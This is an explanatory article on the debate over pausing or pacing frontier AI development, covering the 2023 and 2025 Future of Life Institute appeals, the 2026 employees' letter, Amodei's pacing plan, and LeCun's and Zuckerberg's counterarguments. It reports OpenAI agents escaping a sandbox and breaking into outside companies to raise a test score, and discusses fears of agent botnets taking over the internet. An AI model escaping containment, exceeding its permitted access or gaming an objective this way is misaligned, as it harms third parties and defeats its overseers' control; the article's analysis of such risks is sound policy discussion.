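# Rejecting an AI Pause: The Arguments of Meta's Leaders and Other Executives, and Meta's Own Policy on Stopping

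## What a pause is, and who has asked for one

An AI pause is a temporary stop to training or developing artificial intelligence (AI) models above some level of capability. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Further appeals followed in 2025 and 2026, some for a ban and some only for slower progress. Several leaders of companies that build or supply advanced AI rejected these appeals. The most prominent were Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also trains large AI models.

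### Three meanings of "pausing"

The word covers three arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

In a coordinated pause, several companies or countries together stop training models above an agreed threshold for a limited time. Coordination matters because in a unilateral pause, the one company that stops may fall behind rivals that continue.

In a coordinated slowdown, which its supporters call "pacing", companies keep training models but deliberately raise capabilities more slowly so that safety work can catch up. That work includes testing, security and alignment (the effort to make a system do what its developers and users intend).

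A conditional halt is one company's written promise to stop developing a model if a stated danger appears and the company cannot reduce it. The promise applies whatever competitors do, and it does not restrict the company until a test finds the danger. Companies usually make such promises in a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangers they test for and their response to each. Halting development means the company stops building and training the model. If it halts only deployment, it can keep working on the model but cannot put it to use.

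A pause can be both coordinated and conditional. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on frontier developers (those whose models match or exceed the most capable in existence), proposes a shared scheme in which the results of dangerous-capability tests would trigger a pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and the result measures support for a pause with a trigger, not for a general moratorium that starts on a fixed date. Someone can consistently favour one and oppose the other. Meta's leaders have taken roughly that position, arguing against a coordinated pause or slowdown while Meta's own policy has contained a conditional halt.

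### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers and policymakers would also speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens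 new abilities) and eugenics as precedents for stopping a technology.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue, although critics sometimes read the letter as a call to stop AI altogether. The FAQ described the limit as models "larger than" GPT-4, while the letter had said "more powerful". These are different tests, because a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. Neither phrase specifies a unit of measurement, so a laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to decide for itself which of its projects counted.

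Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The letter's page later showed 31,810 signatures, but the pause never happened.

The Institute's next large appeal, a one-sentence statement published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, in a copy that the Institute's site now dates to March 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement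 on Superintelligence*, the page where people sign, sets a higher bar of "essentially all" such tasks. A ban under the press release's definition would therefore take effect earlier.

This request has no end date, only conditions for lifting it, so it is not a pause in the 2023 sense. But it leaves existing models alone and targets a kind of system that nobody had built. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said in the press release that it was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", and that it only required adequate safety measures before anyone went ahead. That slightly understates the request, which would also give the public something close to a veto.

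AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, including Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement stayed open for signature, and the Institute's web pages give different later totals, 71,390 on one and 134,015 on another. With the statement, the Institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. An organisation that campaigns for that view commissioned the question, so the number deserves some caution.

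### What prompted the 2026 debate

Two developments revived the subject in 2026, this time among people inside the companies. One was a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered real computer systems without permission. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the cloud firm Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. The other development was that AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI systems,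 a loop known as recursive self-improvement. In June, Quartz reported, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had already called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or briefly pause work on the most advanced AI together, arguing that AI was speeding up its own development.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It argues that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, so industry and governments may need "the option to buy time". It adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world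 "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, only for the ability to brake if needed, and its signatories disagree with one another. The list of signatories is probably so long because people who think a slowdown is urgent and people who expect never to need one can both sign.

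CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signatories on the first day and named two supporting non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user captured on launch day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

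People from Meta make up a little over 5% of the launch-day signatories. They include Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research; Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk; and members of the teams that test Meta's models for dangerous capabilities. In a comment beside his signature, Zhao wrote that society might not be ready for the rate at which AI was progressing. The site presents such comments as personal views, not necessarily those of any company, so his signature does not commit Meta to anything. It does show that Meta's chief executive and its chief scientist for AI differed on the subject by the summer of 2026.

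### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the employees' letter, and he went further in an essay over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He cited two developments from that summer. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly June because, he wrote, AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which worried him less for the damage it did than for what a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

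The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
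3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed immediately to the evaluators, but not to slowing down alone. The limits on pace belong to the plan's second step and depend on what others agree to, so the part Anthropic committed to on its own makes a slowdown checkable without starting one. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei opposed any slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed continued restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

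Amodei still thought the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world could teach researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The sequel turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with risk assessments, testing and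 audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

So an executive who tells Amodei that a pause would be a mistake has not yet disagreed with him. The open question between them is whether companies should agree to slow down.

### The people

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook and chief executive of Meta, opposes a coordinated slowdown. So does Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI before joining Meta as chief AI officer in mid-2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he attacked the 2023 letter. He announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of that year to start his own company, so he was not speaking for Meta in his 2026 remarks. Jensen Huang, another opponent, is the chief executive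 of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most large AI models run on.

Altman and Amodei lead the two companies that were furthest ahead in 2026. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, also endorsed it, but he doubted that research would slow and thought companies would more likely hold back new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter, and reports that President Trump said no.

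### What the evidence can show

The reason an executive gives in public may not be his only one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this point against Amodei, whose company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. It applies equally to Zuckerberg, who has rivals to catch, and to Huang, whose customers buy more chips when they race each other.

A written policy records what a company has promised to do, and comparing versions shows how the promise has changed. But nobody knows whether the company will keep its promise until the danger described in the policy appears. Conduct is better evidence of that, because stopping costs money. OpenAI made such a choice when it interrupted training after the July break-in. Outsiders can see the choice more clearly than the motive, however, because a company may delay a model because it is unsafe, not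 good enough to sell, or both.

Researchers use formal models of competition to work out what rival companies would do under certain assumptions, for example that whoever releases first takes most of the market. The conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions, which researchers can test with measurements, along with many of the claims that executives make. For instance, the argument that a pause would hand the lead to China depends on by how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, which researchers can estimate.

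## Yann LeCun's case against pausing

In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter, Yann LeCun argued against a pause in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, founder of the AI education company DeepLearning.ai. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun's first reaction to the letter was that delaying research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning hostility to the spread of knowledge.

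*Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) summarises the views that Ng and LeCun shared. They thought the letter exaggerated the danger, and that a six-month pause would make little difference when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, was several decades away. They also thought laboratories would not keep to a pause unless governments forced them to, which would be worse. LeCun's own reasons were more technical and come down to five claims. Several depend on predictions that can be checked against later events.

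He was still at Meta then. Since leaving, he has spoken as the founder of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which is developing an alternative to today's language models. Even as a Meta officer, he mostly spoke for himself. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his work at the company did "not involve developing products or policies".

### Claim 1: governments should regulate products, not research

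LeCun accepts some regulation. He told Ng that governments should step in when a product endangers the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft. He objected to limits on research and development, which in his view only reduce the knowledge that people need to make the technology better and safer. His example was the printing press. The Catholic Church resisted it, and the press helped cause religious wars but also spread the Enlightenment. The Ottoman Empire stopped it and, in his telling, became an intellectual backwater.

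A good argument for regulating products rather than research is that a regulator who restricts a product can observe what it does to its users, while one who restricts research has to guess what it would have produced and never sees the benefits it prevented. When a listener asked what would justify a pause, LeCun also distinguished products from research. He said that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, rather than imagined harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should ban research because of it.

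LeCun's distinction between research and products is a poor fit for the letter he was criticising. Later in the same conversation he said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because the company no longer revealed how its models worked. The letter concerned GPT-4's successors, so by his own classification it was aimed largely at products. That leaves a narrower disagreement over whether a government may intervene while a company is building a product or only once the public can use it.

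The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on that question because the OpenAI agents responsible were taking a test inside the company, so a rule that took effect at release would not have covered them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reported that LeCun blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (sealed test environments) and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but a badly built sandbox is a fault in how a laboratory conducts its research, and the obvious remedy is a rule about containment during research.

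Ng had allowed for such a rule in 2023. He approved of the containment measures that biologists adopted after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, because a modified virus could escape and spread, but he saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping. He was thinking of a superhuman system outwitting billions of people, and the agents that escaped in 2026 were far from that.

LeCun has also opposed restrictions on access to finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, reportedly over cybersecurity concerns, and Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing* quoted his verdict, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". Two months later the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. LeCun compared this to banning the printing press, and TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quoted him as saying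 "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". He can consistently oppose both measures if he thinks the danger was imaginary, but then his position depends mainly on his estimate of the danger and very little on the distinction between research and products.

### Claim 2: engineers make a technology safe as it matures

LeCun asked Ng how anyone could design seat belts before the car exists. In posts from the same weeks, he compared the debate on AI safety to a debate on airliner safety in 1890 and described the path he thinks every technology takes. Engineers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, release it to a limited extent, fix the problems and then release it widely, at which point governments set safety standards. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him acknowledging that getting things slightly wrong during this "iterative refinement" may hurt some people. *Transcript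 and brief response to twitter conversation* reproduces an exchange in which he wrote that if nobody found a way to make advanced systems safe, the worst that could happen was that "we won't deploy them".

This is a strong objection to the 2023 letter, and Amodei, one of LeCun's chief opponents, raised much the same one in his essay.

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. He wanted society to use a pause to understand the new systems and to build national and international frameworks that protect the public. The seat-belt comparison does not address the second aim. A legislature can write rules on testing, reporting and liability without knowing the technology's final design, and it usually needs years to do so. When a listener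 asked LeCun about his old friend's signature, he attributed it to politics, saying that Bengio distrusts companies that control a technology for profit and dislikes research done in secret. In his post, Bengio instead cited the speed of progress and the need for precaution.

Trial and error works if early failures are small and if somebody stops when they appear. One commenter on *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get, and how reliably institutions like Meta would stop building AI if they could not make it safe. LeCun assumed that there would be enough warning and that institutions would stop, because he thought AI does not differ in kind from earlier technologies. Some of his most eminent colleagues doubt that. He once told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton gave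 any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter, and that Hinton had recently called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Hinton's phrase is weak and does not give a probability, but it is not reassuring either.

The July break-in fits LeCun's sequence fairly well. The failure was small compared with what Amodei fears from stronger agents, people found it, and OpenAI began correcting it. But one correction was to interrupt model training, whereas LeCun had told Ng only that a company should stop deploying a harmful product.

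### Claim 3: language models do not lead to human-level intelligence

LeCun believes machines will surpass people. He told Ng there was "no question" this would happen within the next few decades, and LeCun and Manyika (2026) express the same conviction in *Learning Abstractions* without giving a date. But LeCun denies that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will reach that point.

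His explanation starts with how an LLM generates text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. This is feasible because the number of tokens is finite. But a video has so many possible next frames that nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over them, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. LeCun argues that a system that has to predict all that detail learns little about how the world behaves.

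LeCun wants to build a "world model" instead, which takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action and predicts the state at time t + 1. A machine with such a model can plan, even in an unfamiliar situation, by searching for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead to a target state. To learn a world model from video, he proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and another makes predictions within that representation. The gas laws similarly relate pressure to temperature without tracking the position of each molecule. The main difficulty in training is that the encoder can "collapse" and give the same output for every input, which makes prediction trivially easy, so the model learns nothing.

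A pure LLM, by contrast, does not search. LeCun grants that some newer systems produce many candidate answers and have a second network choose the best. He regards this as a very primitive kind of search, and he says these systems are no longer pure LLMs.

He also argues from quantities of data. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in some 10¹⁵ bytes. (At that rate it takes about 14,000 hours, or nine and a half hours a day for four years.) He compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. The child has received about fifty times as much. But a count of bytes doesn't measure information, and one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. People who are blind from birth also learn to reason and plan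 without visual data.

#### The record since 2023

Most of LeCun's statements about LLMs describe their limits at the time, so few are predictions of what the models would never do. Some are still specific enough to check.

In April 2023 he told Ng that LLMs "can't really plan at all" and could only reproduce plans stored in their memory. This is no longer true of the systems that companies now build from LLMs. OpenAI's agents had to find a route from a locked test environment into Hugging Face. They may have drawn on many recorded break-ins, but their training data cannot have contained a finished plan for that particular chain of obstacles. A defender of LeCun could say that such agents are more than pure LLMs, because developers have added search, tools and further training. That may save the technical claim, but the claim then has no bearing on whether to pause, which depends on what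 the best systems can do.

LeCun's examples from the physical world have held up much better. In his Senate testimony of September 2023, he said that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no domestic robot could do. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said that no robot matches a ten-year-old and that no car drives itself under all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in hours.

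The same report shows that his position on work done at a computer has shifted. He now says that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics because the sequences in those fields are predictable. High scores on coding and mathematics tests in 2026 are consistent with this view, but they are harder to reconcile with the one he put to Ng, which made no exception for either field. A long proof or a large program needs a plan, and a new problem does not come with a stored one. He had already acknowledged to the Senate that the success of LLMs had surprised people in the field, including him.

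Two of LeCun's forecasts have not reached their deadlines. In a speech in Seoul on 27 October 2025, he said that existing LLMs would be obsolete within five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*. He was still at Meta, and The Financial News' *Current AI Understands the Physical World Less Than a Cat* (2025) introduced him by his title there. A year later, LLMs still power the chatbots that people use every day, but the forecast runs until October 2030. In June 2026, after he had left Meta, he said at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" the following year, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The phrase is Amodei's. That forecast can be judged at the end of 2027, though people may disagree about what counts as a genius.

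LeCun has not softened his views since leaving Meta. In a January 2026 interview summarised by NYU's Courant Institute (2026), he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end". In an April lecture at Brown, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

#### What would follow if he is right

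Even if LeCun is right about robots and cars, that does not mean dangerous systems are far away. An agent could hijack computers by writing code, even if it could not fill a dishwasher. Much of the research that would let AI systems improve themselves also consists of coding and mathematics, fields in which LeCun now says LLMs excel.

LeCun has a stronger argument than the lack of robots that can load a dishwasher. He told James Manyika, a senior Google executive, that AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, which companies will not get by making the present models larger. He expects AI to remain "a tool for a long time", with scientists directing diligent AI assistants as a professor directs a doctoral student. He is predicting that humans will keep supplying the ideas. If he is right, faster coding would speed up research without causing runaway progress. Measuring how fast AI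 research is accelerating could test this prediction, but the continued absence of household robots is almost no evidence either way.

### Claim 4: engineers can give machines safe objectives

LeCun told Ng he thought it very improbable that people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be smart enough to give it good objectives. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had already argued in *Scientific American* that a machine would not try to dominate unless it had a motive to. Humans have that motive because they are a social species, they argued, but engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

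The claim is most persuasive when combined with the architecture LeCun proposes. A machine that plans by searching for actions can also have guardrails, which are conditions that every plan must meet. The machine checks these conditions while planning, so it rejects a harmful plan before acting on it. A pure LLM has no such step. Its developers train it by rewarding good answers and correcting bad ones, and LeCun points out that there will always be questions this training did not cover. He concludes that LLMs cannot be reliably controlled. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that many safety researchers agree with him on this, though he differs from them in thinking LLMs are too weak to be a threat.

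Stuart Russell has long disputed LeCun's point about motives, arguing that a machine can be dangerous without wanting power, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, acquire resources and get around obstacles. Guardrails help only if engineers manage to write down everything that matters to people and the world model correctly predicts which plans would violate it.

LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack supports Russell's side. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. OpenAI had asked them for a high score, and they broke into other companies to get one, with no instinct for domination involved. LeCun blames the sandbox. But able engineers at one of the richest laboratories had also set an objective that led to behavior they did not want, a kind of failure he had thought improbable.

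Despite their public quarrel, Bengio and LeCun both think that better design can make AI safe. Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. They disagree about when safety must be settled. The 2025 statement that Bengio signed calls for agreement on safety first, while LeCun expects engineers to solve the problem as they build. AMI Labs is still developing the world models that LeCun's guardrails depend on, so nobody can yet test the guardrails on the kind of system that worries Bengio.

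### Claim 5: warnings serve the companies that issue them

In 2023, a listener asked LeCun whether a few companies would end up owning the most advanced models. He answered "No", because he expected others to catch up quickly. By 2026 he was accusing the leading companies of trying to stop others from catching up. At VivaTech he said companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and he found it arrogant to think that only a few people can be trusted with AI.

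LeCun's charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. Part of this charge is economically sound, because an audit or a licence costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, which can bear it more easily. Regulation could also threaten open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Their developers cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people hold, so a law requiring them to do so would in effect ban these models. LeCun had defended open models in his Senate testimony, arguing that many outside users find flaws faster than one company can, although he accepted that not every model should be open.

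LeCun has offered less support for his claims about motive. According to The Decoder, while at Meta he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" for warning about AGI while building it, and suggested a superiority complex as another explanation. Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded'* reported that in April 2026, in a dispute about jobs, he said people like Amodei were "deluded or biased by their vested interests" in magnifying their own work. These accusations differ, since a deluded person would sincerely believe his warnings rather than use them as a trick.

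LeCun's interview with Forlini appeared less than three weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. In it, he again called Amodei "completely deluded", linked him to effective altruism (a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI, to which Amodei denies belonging), and complained that talk of AI killing everyone terrifies the public. He also called that talk the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which seems to conflict with the charge that companies profit from it. Both could be true if the warnings hurt the whole industry but hurt open rivals more. He would need evidence for that, and his insults neither provide it nor address Amodei's proposals, such as placing outside evaluators inside companies.

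A self-interested warning can still be true. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI. LeCun has interests too, since Meta was giving its models away when he defended openness in the Senate, and AMI Labs stands to gain if investors believe that LLMs are a dead end.

Openness also conflicts with his second claim. His method for making technology safe is to release it on a small scale and take it back if it does harm, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ng reassured his listeners in 2023 that a government could order a company to shut down its servers, but that works only if the model runs nowhere else.

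### If claim 3 is wrong

If LLMs, with added search and tools, do reach human-level ability in the fields that matter for safety, the fifth claim would still hold, because companies can exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one. It would then be a reason to design a slowdown that does not drive out small and open developers. The first claim would hold only in part. Regulating products would still make sense for harms that begin with release, but it would miss those that arise during training and testing.

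If the design already existed, the claim that safety work must wait for one would no longer apply. Following LeCun's own engineering sequence would then mean doing what Amodei recommends, which is to study the prototypes closely before building much stronger ones.

LeCun holds that LLMs cannot be reliably controlled but are harmless because they are weak. If they are no longer weak, by his own account companies are building powerful systems they cannot control. He would then have as good a reason as anyone to want them to wait for a better architecture, perhaps his own.

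If claim 3 is right, a pause would deprive people of useful products for a while, which matters to LeCun because he thinks LLMs spread knowledge as the printing press did. But it would do little to slow progress towards human-level AI, since in his view the paused models would not lead there.

### How far Meta followed him

Meta took LeCun's side on openness. He told the VivaTech audience that Meta's leaders argued every week over whether to release Llama 2, the company's 2023 language model, and that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, pressed hard for release until Zuckerberg agreed. The policy did not last, and French Tech Journal wrote that by June 2026 Meta had "clammed up" and Chinese laboratories led in open models.

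Meta took the opposite course from LeCun on language models. Zuckerberg and Bosworth supported his world-model project inside FAIR, the research division LeCun had founded. But in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new unit, TBD Lab, to connect FAIR with the teams that built Llama, and FAIR was absorbed into the short-term goals of that work. There was also talk of restricting what FAIR's researchers could publish. LeCun left, on good terms by his account.

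Meta also did not adopt LeCun's rule that research should be free of limits. The conditional halt in its 2025 safety framework could apply during the stage he wanted to protect, although Meta, not a government, imposed it. LeCun's Senate testimony, in which he repeatedly wrote "we" for Meta, is the closest he came to an official statement. It is much milder than his conversation with Ng five months earlier and does not mention obscurantism. He supported the White House's voluntary commitments on AI and asked governments to agree on common standards, including requirements for transparency and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

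## Mark Zuckerberg's and Alexandr Wang's case against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg expects superintelligence soon, so he cannot use LeCun's main argument against a pause. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years".

He argues that the worst outcome would be for a few institutions to control superintelligence, and he thinks restrictions on AI make that outcome more likely. This argument goes back to 2024. He added a second argument in September 2026, after Amodei had published a concrete proposal: every company already has enough reason to develop AI at a safe pace, so nobody needs an agreement.

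### From open models to "personal superintelligence"

In 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of what he calls open-source AI. He described it as "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, according to Fortune (2025). But he said on a podcast that year that after a significant change in capabilities, it might no longer be safe to release a model openly. He therefore accepted early on the idea behind the risk thresholds in safety frameworks, that a model could be too dangerous to release openly.

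In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence", an AI that would serve each person as an assistant. In the text, reproduced by VentureBeat, he wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, replied that business owners would use such a system to automate other people's work. Futurism also quoted what Adler had written on leaving, that no lab had a solution to alignment and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time". This is the basic argument for a slowdown, and Zuckerberg did not address it at length until the following summer.

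In September 2025, just after Meta had promised to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, Zuckerberg told the Access podcast why he was in a hurry. Wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", he said, but "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). If superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had built its data centres on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

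He was talking about the risk to Meta's business of building too slowly, not about safety. But the remark shows how much he thought a two-year delay would hurt a company whose rivals kept going. Amodei's case for coordination starts from much the same belief.

### The August 2026 essay

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal column dated 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that the benefits of distributing AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin" (reported in Quartz, 2026). Employees of the leading AI companies published their letter on pacing the same day.

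Zuckerberg's August essay made his case at much greater length. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 6,542 words and 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power". According to *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026), he published it then because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to understand his values first. The essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

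#### Would more time help?

Zuckerberg thinks people who want more time for safety work have the wrong goal. He says they hope that, with enough time, engineers can build a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks no such system can exist, because people want incompatible things and any one system would have to favour some people over others.

Zuckerberg would rely on competing interests to hold each other in check, as democratic institutions do. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. A single owner of a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix flaws in their own. He told Mike Allen in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that putting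 the technology in everybody's hands was "one of the ways to achieve both individual empowerment and checks and balances."

He is right that no system can satisfy everybody, but what safety researchers mean by alignment also includes whether a system will do what anyone intends. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though nobody at the company wanted them to. More time could help engineers with that problem even if people never agree on values.

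Zuckerberg accepts that companies have to solve alignment, and he expects widespread adoption to show when they have. He reasons that billions of people will not adopt agents they distrust, so once billions are using and scrutinising them, companies will have "solved alignment to individuals' interests". Adoption shows that people trust a product, but that trust may be mistaken, especially if the product's failures are rare or appear only in a more capable version. Users who are happy with an agent may also never hear of the harm it does to other people.

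The comparison between lawyers and cybersecurity is also weaker than it looks. Two lawyers argue the same case before the same judge, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, because he proposed that frontier companies commit engineers to help the government secure critical systems in the near term.

He was more cautious about biological weapons. He wrote that there was little precedent to show how likely the danger was, and that society should adjust its strategy if "harmful examples" begin to emerge. This approach, like LeCun's method of trial and error, depends on the first examples being small.

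#### Withholding models and slowing them

The argument about power is stronger against withholding models than against developing them slowly. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's essay that the most dangerous scenario for human control would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". A company that stops training for six months is not keeping anything from the public. If every company slowed down, developers of open models might have time to catch up with the leaders.

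His argument is stronger if the few leading companies set the limits. They would have an interest in rules that kept them ahead, and they would together decide how fast everyone else received a new technology. Amodei expected legal difficulties with this part of his plan.

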